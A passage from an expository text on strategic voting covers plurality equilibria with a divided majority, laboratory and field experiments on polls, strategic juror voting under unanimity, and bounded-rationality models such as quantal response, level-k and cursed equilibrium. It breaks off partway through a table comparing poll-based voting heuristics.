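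2. Each voter casts the ballot with the highest expected gain, given those beliefs. Under plurality, this is the instrumental voter's calculation, which weights differences in utility by the chances of near-ties.
3. The ballots give each candidate a total.
4. The totals must justify the beliefs. If several candidates share the lead, the likely near-ties are among them. If one candidate leads alone, the likely near-ties are between the leader and whoever is second. All other near-ties have a negligible chance.

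At least one such equilibrium always exists, and often there are several. The usual example is a divided majority, in which most voters like two similar candidates better than a third but disagree about which of the two is best. Forsythe, Myerson and colleagues (1996), in *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Candidate Elections*, put groups of fourteen students in this position by paying them according to who won:

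| Voters | Number | Paid if Orange wins | Paid if Green wins | Paid if Blue wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange supporters | 4 | $1.60 | $1.20 | $0.30 |
| Green supporters | 4 | $1.20 | $1.60 | $0.30 |
| Blue supporters | 6 | $0.60 | $0.60 | $1.90 |

Eight of the fourteen voters prefer Orange to Blue, and the same eight prefer Green to Blue. Blue is therefore a Condorcet loser, an option that loses to each of the others head to head. Yet Blue wins a plurality election with six votes if everyone votes honestly.

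Suppose everyone expects a close race between Orange and Blue. A Green supporter who votes for Orange may turn a Blue victory into an Orange one, which is worth 90 cents. A vote for Green is worth almost nothing, because Green is not in contention. All eight majority voters therefore choose Orange, who beats Blue by eight to six, as everyone expected. If everyone instead expects a close race between Green and Blue, the same reasoning leads all eight to vote for Green.

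Now suppose everyone expects Blue to lead, with Orange and Green tied for second. Blue is then equally likely to be in a near-tie with either of them. For an Orange supporter, a vote for Orange is worth half of $1.30, or 65 cents, per near-tie, and a vote for Green is worth half of 90 cents, or 45 cents. Everyone votes honestly and Blue wins by six to four to four, which again confirms the expectation.

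| Expected near-tie | Votes for Orange, Green and Blue | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Orange and Blue | 8, 0, 6 | Orange |
| Green and Blue | 0, 8, 6 | Green |
| Blue with either of the others | 4, 4, 6 | Blue |

The theory does not single out one of the three. Voters need an outside signal, such as a poll or the result of the last election, and must all interpret it the same way. If Orange's supporters expected Green to be the challenger while Green's supporters expected Orange to be, each group would vote for the other's favourite. Blue would win with six votes to four each for Orange and Green, although every voter had responded sensibly to what they expected.

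The theory makes more definite predictions for some other voting rules. Under Borda's rule, the same payoffs give a single equilibrium, a close three-way race. If Blue seemed to have no chance of winning, supporters of Orange and Green would rank Blue second to avoid giving points to each other's candidate, and Blue would catch up.

Bouton and Ogden (2017), in *Ethical Voting in Multicandidate Elections*, object that almost any candidate can be a serious contender in the theory's plurality equilibria, even one whom every voter ranks below some other candidate. They assume that voters are ethical and follow whatever rule is best for their group, rather than calculating individually, and they obtain a single equilibrium in a broad range of cases. The majority's two factions vote honestly if they care a lot about the difference between their favourites, dislike the third candidate only a little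 more than each other's favourite, and are about the same size, and if the minority is small. Otherwise the majority rallies behind one candidate, who can be either favourite when the factions are evenly matched and the minority is a serious threat.

The weaker candidate's supporters all desert only if voters have common knowledge of how the candidates stand. Myatt (2007) instead assumes that voters' information is imprecise. Some of these supporters then switch while others stay, so the majority coordinates only partly. In New York's 1970 Senate election, two candidates split the liberal vote and the Conservative won.

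### Polls as a signal

Forsythe and colleagues had each group hold eight elections in a row, with everyone's payoffs public. Without polls, three of the six plurality groups soon settled on one majority candidate, who won every later round. Coordination was harder in the other groups. In one, two voters kept supporting the weaker majority candidate. In another, several supporters of Blue, the minority candidate, voted for the weaker majority candidate to split the majority again. Some of that candidate's original supporters then returned, and Blue tied with the leader for two rounds.

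Other groups took a non-binding poll before each of their 48 plurality elections. In 44 of these polls, one majority candidate led the other, and that candidate won or tied for first place in 41 of the elections that followed. In the other four polls the two were level, and Blue then won three times and tied once, as the theory predicts for voters with no way to tell the two candidates apart.

Blue's share of victories was 26 per cent without polls and 20 per cent with them, counting ties as fractional victories, but with so few sessions the difference could be due to chance. Two groups used the polls to take turns, electing Orange in one round and Green in the next.

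These students had unusual help, because they knew everyone's preferences and met the same opponents repeatedly. The repetition may matter more than the knowledge. In *The problem of the divided majority*, Granić (2016) ran elections with and without information about the others' preferences. Once voters had enough experience, the Condorcet loser seldom won in either case.

Capozza, Durante and George (2026) find that national electorates do worse. In *Majority Lost*, they linked constituency results from 96 countries to measures of party ideology, and estimated that the Condorcet winner lost 20 to 30 per cent of multiparty elections since 1940 and that the Condorcet loser won about 10 per cent. These figures depend on inferring voters' rankings from the parties' positions. In four experiments around Indian elections, with more than 4,000 participants, they also gave voters polls for their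 own constituency. Voters changed their beliefs a little, but their voting intentions moved by two percentage points at most. Undecided voters responded more, becoming seven points more likely to support a party with a chance of winning. Capozza and colleagues favour the explanation that voters' expressive attachment to a party outweighs what they learn from a poll, so better information may not help voters who aren't trying to coordinate.

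### Groups that elect a leader once

Voters in a one-off election among strangers have little basis for predicting what the others will do. In *Nash without Numbers*, Gemp, Lanctot and colleagues (2026) examined 115 such elections from an online version of Lost at Sea, a group exercise. Groups of four elected a leader whose quiz score would set everyone's pay. Each member rated their willingness to lead from 0 to 10 and ranked the other three. The two most willing members became the candidates, and the other two members' rankings decided between them. Everyone also reported whom they wanted to win.

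In about 70 per cent of the groups, at least one member could have obtained a result they preferred by changing only their own answers. For example, a participant called Koala ranked themselves third among the possible leaders but stated a high willingness to lead, and won. If Koala had stated a low willingness, the contest would have been between Lion and Chicken, whom Koala had ranked first and second.

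Koala's mistake had nothing to do with ranking the others, so the 70 per cent is not a rate of mistaken votes. The calculation also compares each member's answers with what the others actually submitted, which nobody could see at the time, so a member who made a reasonable guess and was unlucky counts as having failed to play the equilibrium. In the same group, the method also wrongly flagged Chicken as able to gain, as Gemp and colleagues found on inspection. The result is strong evidence that one-off groups don't reach the equilibria that complete information would imply, but weaker evidence that their members reasoned badly.

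### Jurors who share a goal

In all these elections, voters wanted different winners. Members of a jury may want the same thing, a correct verdict, and differ only in their evidence. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 says that if each of n jurors, with n odd, is independently right with probability p > ½ and votes on their own evidence, the majority is right with probability

Σ_{k > n/2} C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

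where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k jurors from n. This exceeds p, rises with n and approaches 1. Three jurors who are each right 70 per cent of the time reach the right verdict 78 per cent of the time, and eleven such jurors 92 per cent.

In 1996 the political scientists David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks objected that the theorem assumes jurors vote as they would if they were deciding alone. A juror's vote matters only when it changes the verdict, and how the others must have voted for that to happen is also evidence. They proved that voting on one's own evidence is an equilibrium only in special cases, roughly when the voting rule already requires the number of votes that makes the best use of everyone's evidence. Majority rule among three equally reliable jurors is such a case if guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand. A juror's vote then changes the verdict only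 when the other two disagree, and their evidence cancels out.

Under unanimity it does not cancel out. Suppose that conviction needs all three votes and that anything less acquits. One juror's evidence, or signal, points to innocence. If the others vote guilty only when their signals say so, this juror's vote matters only when both have guilty signals. Each guilty signal multiplies the odds of guilt by 7/3, and the innocent signal multiplies them by 3/7. Starting from even odds, the juror should put the odds at

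3/7 × 7/3 × 7/3 = 7/3,

which is a 70 per cent chance of guilt. A juror who wants the likelier verdict should therefore vote guilty, against their own evidence.

Not everyone can do this all the time. If the others always voted guilty, their votes would say nothing about the defendant, and the juror should go back to relying on the signal. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer worked out the balance in 1998. Let σ be the probability that a juror with an innocent signal votes guilty. Each of the others then votes guilty with probability 0.7 + 0.3σ if the defendant is guilty, and 0.3 + 0.7σ if not. The juror is indifferent between the two votes when

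0.3 (0.7 + 0.3σ)² = 0.7 (0.3 + 0.7σ)²,

which gives σ ≈ 0.31. For six jurors the same method gives 0.65.

| Jury | Votes needed to convict | Guilty votes by jurors with innocent signals | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | none | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 3 | none | 2.7% | 65.7% |
| 3 | 3 | 31% | 14.1% | 49.9% |
| 6 | 4 | none | 7.0% | 25.6% |
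| 6 | 6 | 65% | 18.6% | 48.5% |

Unanimity protects the innocent better than majority rule with three jurors, but worse with six. As the jury grows, the chance of convicting an innocent defendant approaches 23 per cent under unanimity and zero under majority rule. In Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote*, Feddersen says the unanimity rule creates "perverse incentives" for jurors.

Real jurors ought to convict only if they are much more than 50 per cent sure of guilt. A juror who requires 90 per cent would not vote guilty when only 70 per cent sure. But in a jury of five, one innocent signal and four guilty ones put the probability of guilt at 93 per cent, which meets that standard. With a stricter standard the problem still arises, but it starts at a larger jury size. Discussion is a better defence. Jurors who want the same verdict have every reason to share their evidence, and once they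 have done so honestly, they learn nothing new from being pivotal.

### Whether people draw the inference

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested the theory on groups of three or six people, who had to decide which of two jars the experimenters had chosen. Each member privately saw one coloured ball, which indicated the right jar 70 per cent of the time. Some groups decided by majority and others by unanimity, and some took a straw poll first.

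Under unanimity without a straw poll, subjects whose signal was the equivalent of innocence voted for the equivalent of guilt 36 per cent of the time in groups of three, close to the predicted 31 per cent. In groups of six they did so 48 per cent of the time, well below the predicted 65 per cent. The verdicts contradicted the theory more sharply, as unanimous juries convicted fewer innocent defendants than majority juries did, according to the working-paper version, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), *An Experimental Study of Jury Decisions*. The shortfall in guilty votes explains part of this. At a rate of 48 per cent, a jury of six would convict about 7 per cent of innocent defendants, compared with 19 per cent at the predicted rate. Random mistakes probably explain more, because one stray vote for innocence acquits under unanimity, whereas under majority rule a stray vote for guilt can complete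 a conviction.

*An Experimental Study of Strategic Voting and Accuracy of Verdicts*, which used larger juries and a stricter standard of proof, also found strategic voting, but generally less than Feddersen and Pesendorfer predict. In Li and Suzuki's *Jury Voting without Objective Probability* (2015), subjects voted differently under majority and unanimity rules in the way the theory implies, even though they were given no explicit probabilities.

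A related prediction is that people with no evidence will sometimes abstain. Suppose two voters want the right answer, but one knows it and the other has no idea. The uninformed voter should abstain, because their vote would either match the expert's and change nothing, or create a tie and possibly spoil the result. Economists call this the swing voter's curse. *Aggregating Information by Voting* explains that the name comes from the winner's curse in auctions, where making the highest bid suggests that the bidder has overestimated the prize. If a third person always votes for a regardless of the facts, the uninformed voter should vote for b, to cancel that vote and leave the decision to the expert.

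Marco Battaglini, Rebecca Morton and Thomas Palfrey tested both predictions in *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (2010). They varied the number of partisans, who always voted for the same option, and how likely each option was to be correct. Uninformed subjects tended to abstain when there were no partisans and to vote against the partisans when there were some. Their votes didn't completely offset those of the partisans, but turnout, margins of victory and the share of correct decisions followed the predictions closely.

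People in these experiments might behave as the theory predicts without reasoning as it describes. In the unanimity equilibrium, a juror with an innocent signal is indifferent between the two votes, so neither vote is a mistake and only the overall rate of each vote can be tested. Subjects may also misjudge how the other people in their group will behave, so a vote that looks like poor reasoning could be a good response to a wrong belief.

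Esponda and Vespa (2014), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, removed both difficulties by giving each subject two computers as fellow voters and announcing how the computers would vote. The group had to match the colour of a ball, red or blue, by majority vote. Only the computers saw the ball. If it was red, both voted red. If it was blue, each voted blue with a certain probability and otherwise voted red.

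Suppose the ball has a 70 per cent chance of being red, and a computer that sees a blue ball votes blue half the time. If the ball is red, both computers vote red and decide the result. The subject's vote counts only when the computers disagree, which can happen only if the ball is blue, so voting blue is best however likely red is. It makes the group right 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with 77.5 per cent for voting red.

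In Esponda and Vespa's experiment, between 50 and 80 per cent of subjects failed to vote optimally, depending on the feedback they received. Esponda and Vespa also had subjects vote after seeing the computers' votes. Subjects had to make the same inference, that a blue vote from a computer means a blue ball, but found it much easier when they had seen the vote than when they had to imagine it. Their main difficulty was with contingent reasoning, which means comparing actions in each possible case without having observed which case is true.

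This difficulty also arises outside voting. Esponda and Vespa (2024), in *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, studied several classic anomalies, including overbidding in auctions, in which a choice affects the payoff only in some circumstances. Directing people's attention to those circumstances often changed their choices, and this effect accounted for a large part of the anomalies. In an experiment on belief updating, Aina, Amelio and Bruett found that people treat a hypothetical signal as less informative than a real one. A juror who does this would learn too little from imagining that the others had voted guilty.

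If so, the order of voting should matter to a committee whose members share a goal. Eddie Dekel and Michele Piccione proved in 2000 that voting in turn can have the same equilibrium as voting all at once, because a rational juror already takes into account how others must have voted for their own vote to be decisive. But seeing those votes made a large difference to Esponda and Vespa's subjects.

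## Voters who err, think a few steps ahead or misread others

In equilibrium, every voter has correct expectations about the others and casts the best ballot given those expectations. The students in Duffy and Tavits's laboratory elections misjudged their chance of being decisive and often acted against their own estimates. Economists have developed weaker versions of equilibrium that allow for such mistakes, and three have been influential in work on voting. In quantal response equilibrium, voters' expectations are correct but they sometimes choose the wrong ballot. In level-k and cognitive hierarchy models, voters choose their best ballot but expect the others to reason less far than they do. In cursed equilibrium, voters know how often the others will vote each way but neglect how those votes depend on the others' information.

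### Mistakes that depend on what they cost

Someone who has to say which of two lights is brighter seldom errs when the difference is large, but does little better than guess when it is tiny. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, applied this idea to games. In the usual version, called logit, a voter who expects utility U_j from ballot j casts it with probability

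P_j = exp(λU_j) / Σ_k exp(λU_k).

The precision parameter λ measures how strongly choices respond to payoffs. At λ = 0 every ballot is equally likely, and as λ grows the voter almost always picks the best one. Each U_j depends on how the others vote, and they follow the same formula. In a quantal response equilibrium, the probabilities everyone expects are the ones the formula gives when voters act on those expectations, so voters allow correctly for one another's mistakes. As mistakes disappear, the equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium. In almost all games the logit version selects just one Nash equilibrium, which is useful because voting games often have many.

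*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* adds mistakes of this kind to the theory of strategic juries, which lets the theory account for both individual votes and verdicts.

Because the formula depends on the size of payoffs, it can imply, oddly, that people in mass elections vote almost at random. Suppose the better of two ballots is worth 10 units more when it is pivotal. Among a million evenly divided voters, the chance of a tie is about 0.0008, so the better ballot is worth only 0.008 units more on average. With λ = 1, the voter picks it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.008)), or 50.2 per cent of the time. On a committee where the same ballot is pivotal one time in five, the average difference is 2 units and the voter picks it 88 per cent of the time.

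A value of λ fitted to a laboratory group therefore can't be applied unchanged to a mass election, because it would predict that people choose between candidates almost at random. To get back to 88 per cent, λ would have to be 250. Alternatively, a theorist could add an expressive reward of 2 units for supporting the better candidate, but that reward would then explain nearly all the votes.

The same property helps explain turnout. If voting costs half a unit and almost never changes the result, a person with λ = 1 still votes 38 per cent of the time, so turnout doesn't collapse as the electorate grows. But if people were equally prone to mistakes when choosing a candidate, those who voted by mistake would choose almost at random.

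### Twelve voters and a second choice

In *Information and strategic voting*, Tyszler and Schram (2015) tested the logit model on 288 students in Amsterdam. Each electorate of twelve held 40 plurality elections. Before each election, the computer gave every voter one of the rankings abc, bca or cab at random, so majority preferences often formed a cycle. A voter earned 10 points if their first choice won and 1 point if their last choice did. The second choice was worth 3 points in some electorates and 8 in others. Half the electorates also learned how many voters held each ranking.

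Without that information, it is an equilibrium for everyone to vote honestly, whether the second choice is worth 3 points or 8. The logit model predicts that some voters will still vote for their second choice, and that more will do so when it is worth 8, because they then lose less by making this mistake. Tyszler and Schram estimated the size of the errors beforehand from a pilot in São Paulo and used the same value (equivalent to a λ of about 1.8) for all four treatments.

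| Value of second choice | Voters know the distribution of rankings | Predicted votes for second choice | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | no | 6% | 5% |
| 3 | yes | 16% | 17% |
| 8 | no | 31% | 19% |
| 8 | yes | 31% | 25% |

The predictions were accurate when the second choice was worth 3 points and too high when it was worth 8. The model also wrongly predicted that, when the second choice was worth little, voters who liked the front-runner least would desert their favourite more often than voters who ranked the front-runner second. The first group deserted less often, 29 per cent of the time against 44. The favourite's popularity had the strongest influence, and supporters of the least popular option deserted most, usually more than half the time. The model's failures were visible because λ was fixed in advance, but the experiment doesn't show whether the same value would work for an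 electorate much larger than twelve.

### What quantal response can rule out

Most applications choose λ after seeing the data. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) examines how much a good fit then proves. In the general form of the model, each player adds a random error to the value of each action and takes whichever action then looks best. The errors average zero, and one particular distribution of them gives the logit formula. The paper proves that if the distribution can be chosen freely, the model can match any pattern of choices in any game, as long as every action has some chance of being chosen. This remains true if the errors on different actions must be independent, or if they must all have the same distribution, but requiring both restricts what the model can fit.

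An example in Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, shows how errors that average zero can lead a voter to choose the worse ballot most of the time. Suppose two ballots are worth 1 and 2 units. The voter always values the better ballot correctly, but the error on the worse one is +2 nine times in ten and −18 one time in ten. The worse ballot therefore appears to be worth 3 units 90 per cent of the time, and the voter casts it whenever it does.

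Goeree, Holt and Palfrey wrote in reply to an earlier draft of the criticism. They accepted the mathematics and proposed to exclude such cases by four conditions on how people choose:

- Every action has some chance of being chosen.
- The probabilities change smoothly with the payoffs.
- Raising the payoff of one action, with the others fixed, makes that action more likely.
- An action that pays more is more likely than one that pays less.

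These conditions yield predictions even without the logit formula. Suppose Row chooses Up or Down and Column chooses Left or Right. Row wins 1 from Up–Left and Down–Right and loses 1 otherwise, and Column's payoffs are the reverse. If Row's prize for Up–Left rises to 9 and Column's payoffs stay the same, Row still plays Up half the time in the Nash equilibrium, since anything else would give Column a reason to favour one side. Under the four conditions, Row must play Up at least half the time and Column must play Left between a sixth and a half of the time. Only 16.7 per cent of all possible pairs of probabilities satisfy this. Row must also play Up more often as the prize rises, as happens in experiments.

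The reply shows that the model can be tested, but a good fit to one game is still weak evidence for it. Haile and colleagues recommend comparing behaviour across games while holding the errors fixed. Experimenters have usually estimated a new λ for each treatment, and where they have held it constant the results have often been poor. The best-fitting value also changes as players gain experience. Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2019), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, have since developed a test based on inequalities that the choice probabilities must satisfy, without assuming the logit formula.

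One reason λ might change is that errors may grow with the stakes. Goeree and colleagues observe that a 25-cent error is unlikely in a decision about pennies but common in one about hundreds of dollars. If voters' errors also shrank as their ballots mattered less, the 50.2 per cent figure would no longer follow. The theorist would then need a rule for how errors change with the size of the electorate, which can't be found by studying laboratory groups of a single size.

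### Thinking one or two steps ahead

In level-k models, players choose the best response to what they expect others to do, but their expectations may be wrong. A level-0 player does not reason about the others. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and chooses the best response, a level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1, and so on. In the cognitive hierarchy model, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong published in 2004, players at each level expect a mixture of all the lower levels. In both models, no player expects anyone else to reason as far as they do.

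In most games, researchers assume that level-0 players act at random. *Cognitive Hierarchy and Voting Manipulation* (Elkind, Grandi and colleagues, 2017) instead assumes that they always vote honestly, since an honest ballot is the obvious one to cast without further thought. In one example, four people choose among a, b and c. Each names two options, the option named most often wins, and ties go to the earlier letter. Voters 1 and 2 rank the options b, c, a, voter 3 ranks them a, c, b, and voter 4 ranks them c, b, a.

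| Ballots of voters 1 and 2 | a | b | c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest (b and c) | 1 | 3 | 4 | c |
| One names b and a instead | 2 | 3 | 3 | b |
| Both name b and a instead | 3 | 3 | 2 | a |

Either voter can elect their favourite, b, by naming a instead of c. If both do it, they elect a, which they both like least. Two level-1 voters make this mistake because each expects the other to be honest. Under the level-k assumption, two level-2 voters each expect the other to lie and therefore vote honestly, so c wins. Two level-3 voters elect a again. The voters get b only if one lies and the other doesn't, as when a level-1 voter meets a level-2 voter. The two ways this can happen are the Nash equilibria in which neither voter randomizes, but the situation doesn't determine which of them should lie. The same problem arises under plurality. In an example from Grandi, Hughes and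 colleagues (2017), *Gibbard–Satterthwaite Games for k-Approval Voting Rules*, two voters each switch to the other's favourite, and their switches cancel out.

In the cognitive hierarchy, a level-2 voter doesn't know whether the other voter is honest or at level 1. Voters in Elkind and colleagues' model have only rankings, so the model assigns no probabilities to these two cases. It rules out a ballot only if another ballot is never worse and sometimes better. In the example, both the honest ballot and the lie pass this test. In one of their plurality examples with four options, a level-2 voter could reasonably vote for any option except their least favourite. So the theory often doesn't determine how a sophisticated voter will vote.

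It can also explain votes that look pointless. Suppose six people vote by plurality, ties go to a, and honest voting would give a, b and c two votes each. Voter 6, who ranks the options c, b, a, can make b win by voting for it if the others are honest. Voter 1, who ranks them c, a, b, can't gain by lying if the others are honest, but can guard against voter 6's switch by voting for a. If voter 6 stays honest, a still wins. If voter 6 switches, a and b tie with three votes each, and a wins the tie.

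Finding a level-2 ballot can be much harder than finding a level-1 ballot. When each voter names k options, finding a level-1 ballot is computationally easy for any k. Finding a level-2 ballot is easy under plurality (k = 1) but NP-hard when k is four or more. *Cognitive Hierarchy and Voting Manipulation* stops at level 2, on the ground that few voters are likely to go beyond it.

An experiment on committees supports the idea that people think only a few steps ahead, although it did not test level-k directly. In *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (Agranov, Ali and colleagues, 2025), groups of three divided a sum by majority vote, with fixed default payments if every proposal failed. With one round of proposals, the proposer's cheapest partner is the member with the lower default payment. With two rounds, a member with a high default payment may be cheaper,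 because the next proposer would leave that member out. Students at the University of California, Irvine, almost always picked the right partner in one-round games when they bought a single vote, but picked the wrong one nearly two-thirds of the time in two-round games. Students at Caltech, who have higher mathematics scores, made this mistake 12 per cent of the time with two rounds and 25 per cent with three. Some of the change in longer games occurred because voters also began to reward fair proposals.

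*Essays in Theoretical Political Economy* (Winter, 2019) explains wasted votes using level-k voters, who reason only a limited number of steps ahead. In a model with two large candidates and one small one, people vote for a hopeless candidate under plurality because they haven't worked out that they should abandon that candidate. When plurality and instant runoff elect the same candidate, instant runoff never requires more steps of reasoning than plurality. Expressive voters would waste their votes in the same way, so wasted votes alone don't show that people reason too little.

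Elkind and colleagues face a similar difficulty when they cite the 97,488 votes for Nader in Florida in 2000 as evidence of committed honest voters. No Nader supporter could have elected Gore alone, so level-1 supporters would also have voted for Nader. For the same reason, the model is of little use for studying large elections. It fails even for the fourteen students in the divided-majority experiment of Forsythe and colleagues. When all ballots are honest, no single voter can change the winner by switching, so the model predicts that voters at every level stay honest and Blue always wins, which is far from what happened.

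### Missing what a vote reveals

*Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) models people who know how others behave on average but underestimate how much that behaviour depends on private information. Each player acts as if, with probability χ, the others' actions were unrelated to their private information. At χ = 0 this is the ordinary equilibrium of a game with private information, and at χ = 1 the player is fully cursed and learns nothing from others' actions. Otherwise, beliefs are correct and choices are optimal.

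Suppose a used car is equally likely to be worthless or to be worth 3,000 dollars to the buyer and 2,000 to the seller, and only the seller knows which. At a price of 1,000 dollars, the seller will sell only if the car is worthless. A fully cursed buyer values the car at the average, 1,500 dollars, and buys it.

Jurors can make the same mistake. In the jury of three that must convict unanimously, a rational juror with an innocent signal puts the probability of guilt at 70 per cent when their vote is pivotal, if the others follow their signals. A cursed juror discounts the evidence in the others' votes and puts it at

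0.7 − 0.4χ.

At χ = 1 the estimate is 30 per cent, which is what the juror's own signal implies. It crosses 50 per cent at χ = ½, so a juror who is at least that cursed votes innocent, and honest voting becomes an equilibrium again. Below that value, some jurors with innocent signals vote guilty, but fewer than the 31 per cent who do so in the ordinary equilibrium. At χ = 0.3, about 16 per cent do.

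Cursed voting changes what a voting rule can achieve in a large electorate. Suppose a proposal needs 80 per cent of the votes, everyone wants to pass it only if it is good, and each voter's signal is right 70 per cent of the time. Fully cursed voters follow their signals, so a good proposal gets about 70 per cent and fails. Rational voters would see that an unfavourable signal matters less under such a strict rule, and some who received one would still vote yes. Good proposals would then pass, and bad ones would still fail. A designer who expects cursed voters therefore has to choose a threshold that works when people follow their own signals.

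Cursed voters also trust silent candidates too much. If candidates can prove facts about their past, rational voters assume the worst of a candidate who discloses nothing, so every candidate whose record is better than the worst possible discloses it. Cursed voters may think that good candidates stay silent too, which lets candidates with mildly bad records hide them. Eyster and Rabin found this pattern in an earlier experiment on disclosure.

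Across the experiments Eyster and Rabin analysed, which also covered trading and auctions, any χ between 0 and 0.6 fitted better than full rationality, with one exception in a single condition. The jury data were weaker evidence, with no direct support for the model in small juries and some in larger ones. Eyster and Rabin acknowledge that the model makes unrealistic predictions in some settings, and that its predictions can depend on how a theorist writes down the same game. When voters simply want different winners, and nobody's payoff depends on what others know, cursed equilibrium is the same as ordinary equilibrium, so it can't explain why a divided majority fails to coordinate.

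### Three predictions for one jury

All the models apply to the jury of three. The table gives the share of guilty votes each model predicts when a correct verdict is worth 10 units and level-0 jurors follow their signals. The level-2 row uses the level-k assumption that all the other jurors are at level 1.

| Model | Majority rule, innocent signal | Unanimity, innocent signal | Unanimity, guilty signal |
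|---|---|---|---|
| Full rationality | 0% | 31% | 100% |
| Quantal response, λ = 1 | 14% | 40% | 97% |
| Level 1 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Level 2 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Cursed, χ = 0.3 | 0% | 16% | 100% |
| Cursed, χ of ½ or more | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Level-1 jurors all vote guilty under unanimity because they expect the others' votes to reflect their signals. Level-2 jurors expect the others to vote guilty regardless, so they follow their own signals. These predictions depend heavily on how level-0 jurors are assumed to vote. If they voted at random, their votes would reveal nothing, so level-1 jurors would follow their signals and level-2 jurors would vote guilty.

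The jury experimenters observed a rate of 36 per cent in groups of three. Quantal response can produce that figure with a λ somewhat above 1, and so can a population with 36 per cent of jurors at level 1 and the rest at level 0 or 2. Cursed equilibrium cannot, because it never predicts more than 31 per cent. In groups of six they observed 48 per cent against a rational prediction of 65, and cursed equilibrium fits that figure with a moderate χ. Quantal response with λ = 1 also gives 48 per cent for six jurors, but only because they are so rarely pivotal that the model has them voting almost at random. Even jurors with guilty signals would vote guilty just 55 per cent of the time.

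An average voting rate therefore can't identify the model, but other data could. Repeated votes by the same person would help, since a level-k juror always votes the same way in the same situation, while a quantal response juror's vote can vary. Raising the reward for a correct verdict should bring votes closer to the rational prediction under quantal response and change nothing under the other two models. Experimenters could also ask jurors how often they expect the others to vote guilty, which level-k jurors should get wrong and jurors in the other two models should get right.

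In practice the models overlap. Level-k and cursed equilibrium rule out some votes, so a few stray ballots would refute them, and researchers usually have to add errors to both. After accounting for how much each error reduced a juror's expected payoff, Eyster and Rabin found that jurors erred in the cursed direction more often than in the opposite one. In *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer studied players who differ in λ and underestimate how precisely others choose, and found that the cognitive hierarchy is a special case of this kind of model.

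Esponda and Vespa find that people learn more easily from votes they have seen than from votes they must imagine. This is a problem for cursed equilibrium in particular, because the same χ applies in both cases, so a cursed juror learns too little from other people's votes whether or not the juror has seen them.

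## Rules of thumb based on polls

To find the best ballot in a plurality election, a voter has to compare the chances of different near-ties. A poll gives only each candidate's score, from which few people could work out how likely any two candidates are to tie. Cursed and level-k voters have wrong beliefs but still choose the ballot with the highest expected payoff. In other models, voters skip this calculation and apply a simple rule to the poll results.

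*Modeling People's Voting Behavior with Poll Information* (Fairstein, Lauz and colleagues, 2019) compares several such rules using a poll of 295 voters. The letters a to e label the candidates in the voter's order of preference.

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the voter if elected | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Votes in the poll | 25 | 70 | 20 | 100 | 80 |

The two candidates the voter likes least are ahead, and the favourite is almost last.

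### Different rules, same poll

A k-pragmatist votes for their favourite among the k most popular candidates in a poll. Reijngoud and Endriss formalised this rule. In this poll the 2-pragmatist chooses between d and e, and votes for d. The 3-pragmatist also considers b and votes for b, and the 4-pragmatist votes for a. The rule uses only the candidates' order in the poll, so a 2-pragmatist votes for d whether d leads e by one vote or by fifty.

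Local dominance also uses the poll scores. Meir, Lev and Rosenschein (2014), in *A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria*, assume that the voter considers every result close to the poll possible but assigns them no probabilities. In Fairstein and colleagues' version, each candidate's true score may differ from the poll by up to rn votes, where n is the number of voters and r is the voter's uncertainty. One vote locally dominates another if it is never worse for the voter, and sometimes better, in the results within those limits. Conitzer and colleagues apply the same test to false ballots.

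The voter doesn't have to check all these results. In the extreme case the leader's true score is rn lower than the poll and a challenger's is rn higher, so the possible winners are the candidates who score at least

s_max − 2rn,

where s_max is the leader's score. If there are two or more possible winners, the voter chooses their favourite among them. If there is only one, no ballot can change the result and the voter stays honest.

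With r = 0.01, the threshold is about 94 votes. Only d can win, so the voter votes for a. With r around 0.04, only d and e can win, and the voter votes for d. With r = 0.08, the threshold is about 53 votes, b, d and e can win, and the voter votes for b. Above about 0.13, a can also win, and the voter votes honestly for a again. A voter who trusts the poll completely therefore votes for a because nothing can change the result, while a voter who hardly trusts it votes for a because a might win.

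Leader bias is a tendency to vote for the poll leader even when the voter prefers the candidate most likely to overtake the leader. Fairstein and colleagues add it to local dominance by assuming that a voter who sees only one possible winner votes for that candidate. With r = 0.01, this voter chooses d instead of a.

Fairstein and colleagues' own rule, attainability-utility, gives each candidate x the score

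(ε + u(x))^α × A(x)^(2−α), with A(x) = ½ + (1/π) arctan(β(s(x) − 1/m)),

and the voter chooses the candidate with the highest score. Here u(x) is the candidate's value to the voter, s(x) is the candidate's share of the poll, m is the number of candidates, and ε is a small constant that keeps a candidate worth nothing from automatically scoring zero. A(x), the attainability, is a rough stand-in for the chance of winning. It equals ½ for a candidate with an average share of the poll, and β sets how sharply it responds to differences in the poll. The weight α runs from 0, for a voter who always follows the leader, to 2, for a voter who is always honest.

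With β = 10, the attainabilities of a to e are 0.23, 0.61, 0.21, 0.80 and 0.70. If α is 1, the rule multiplies value by attainability (ignoring ε), which gives 9.1 for a, 18.4 for b, 4.1 for c, 8.0 for d and 0 for e, so the voter chooses b. The voter would choose d if α were below about 0.4, and a if it were above about 1.55.

| Rule | Setting | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| k-pragmatist | k = 2 | d |
| k-pragmatist | k = 3 | b |
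| k-pragmatist | k = 4 | a |
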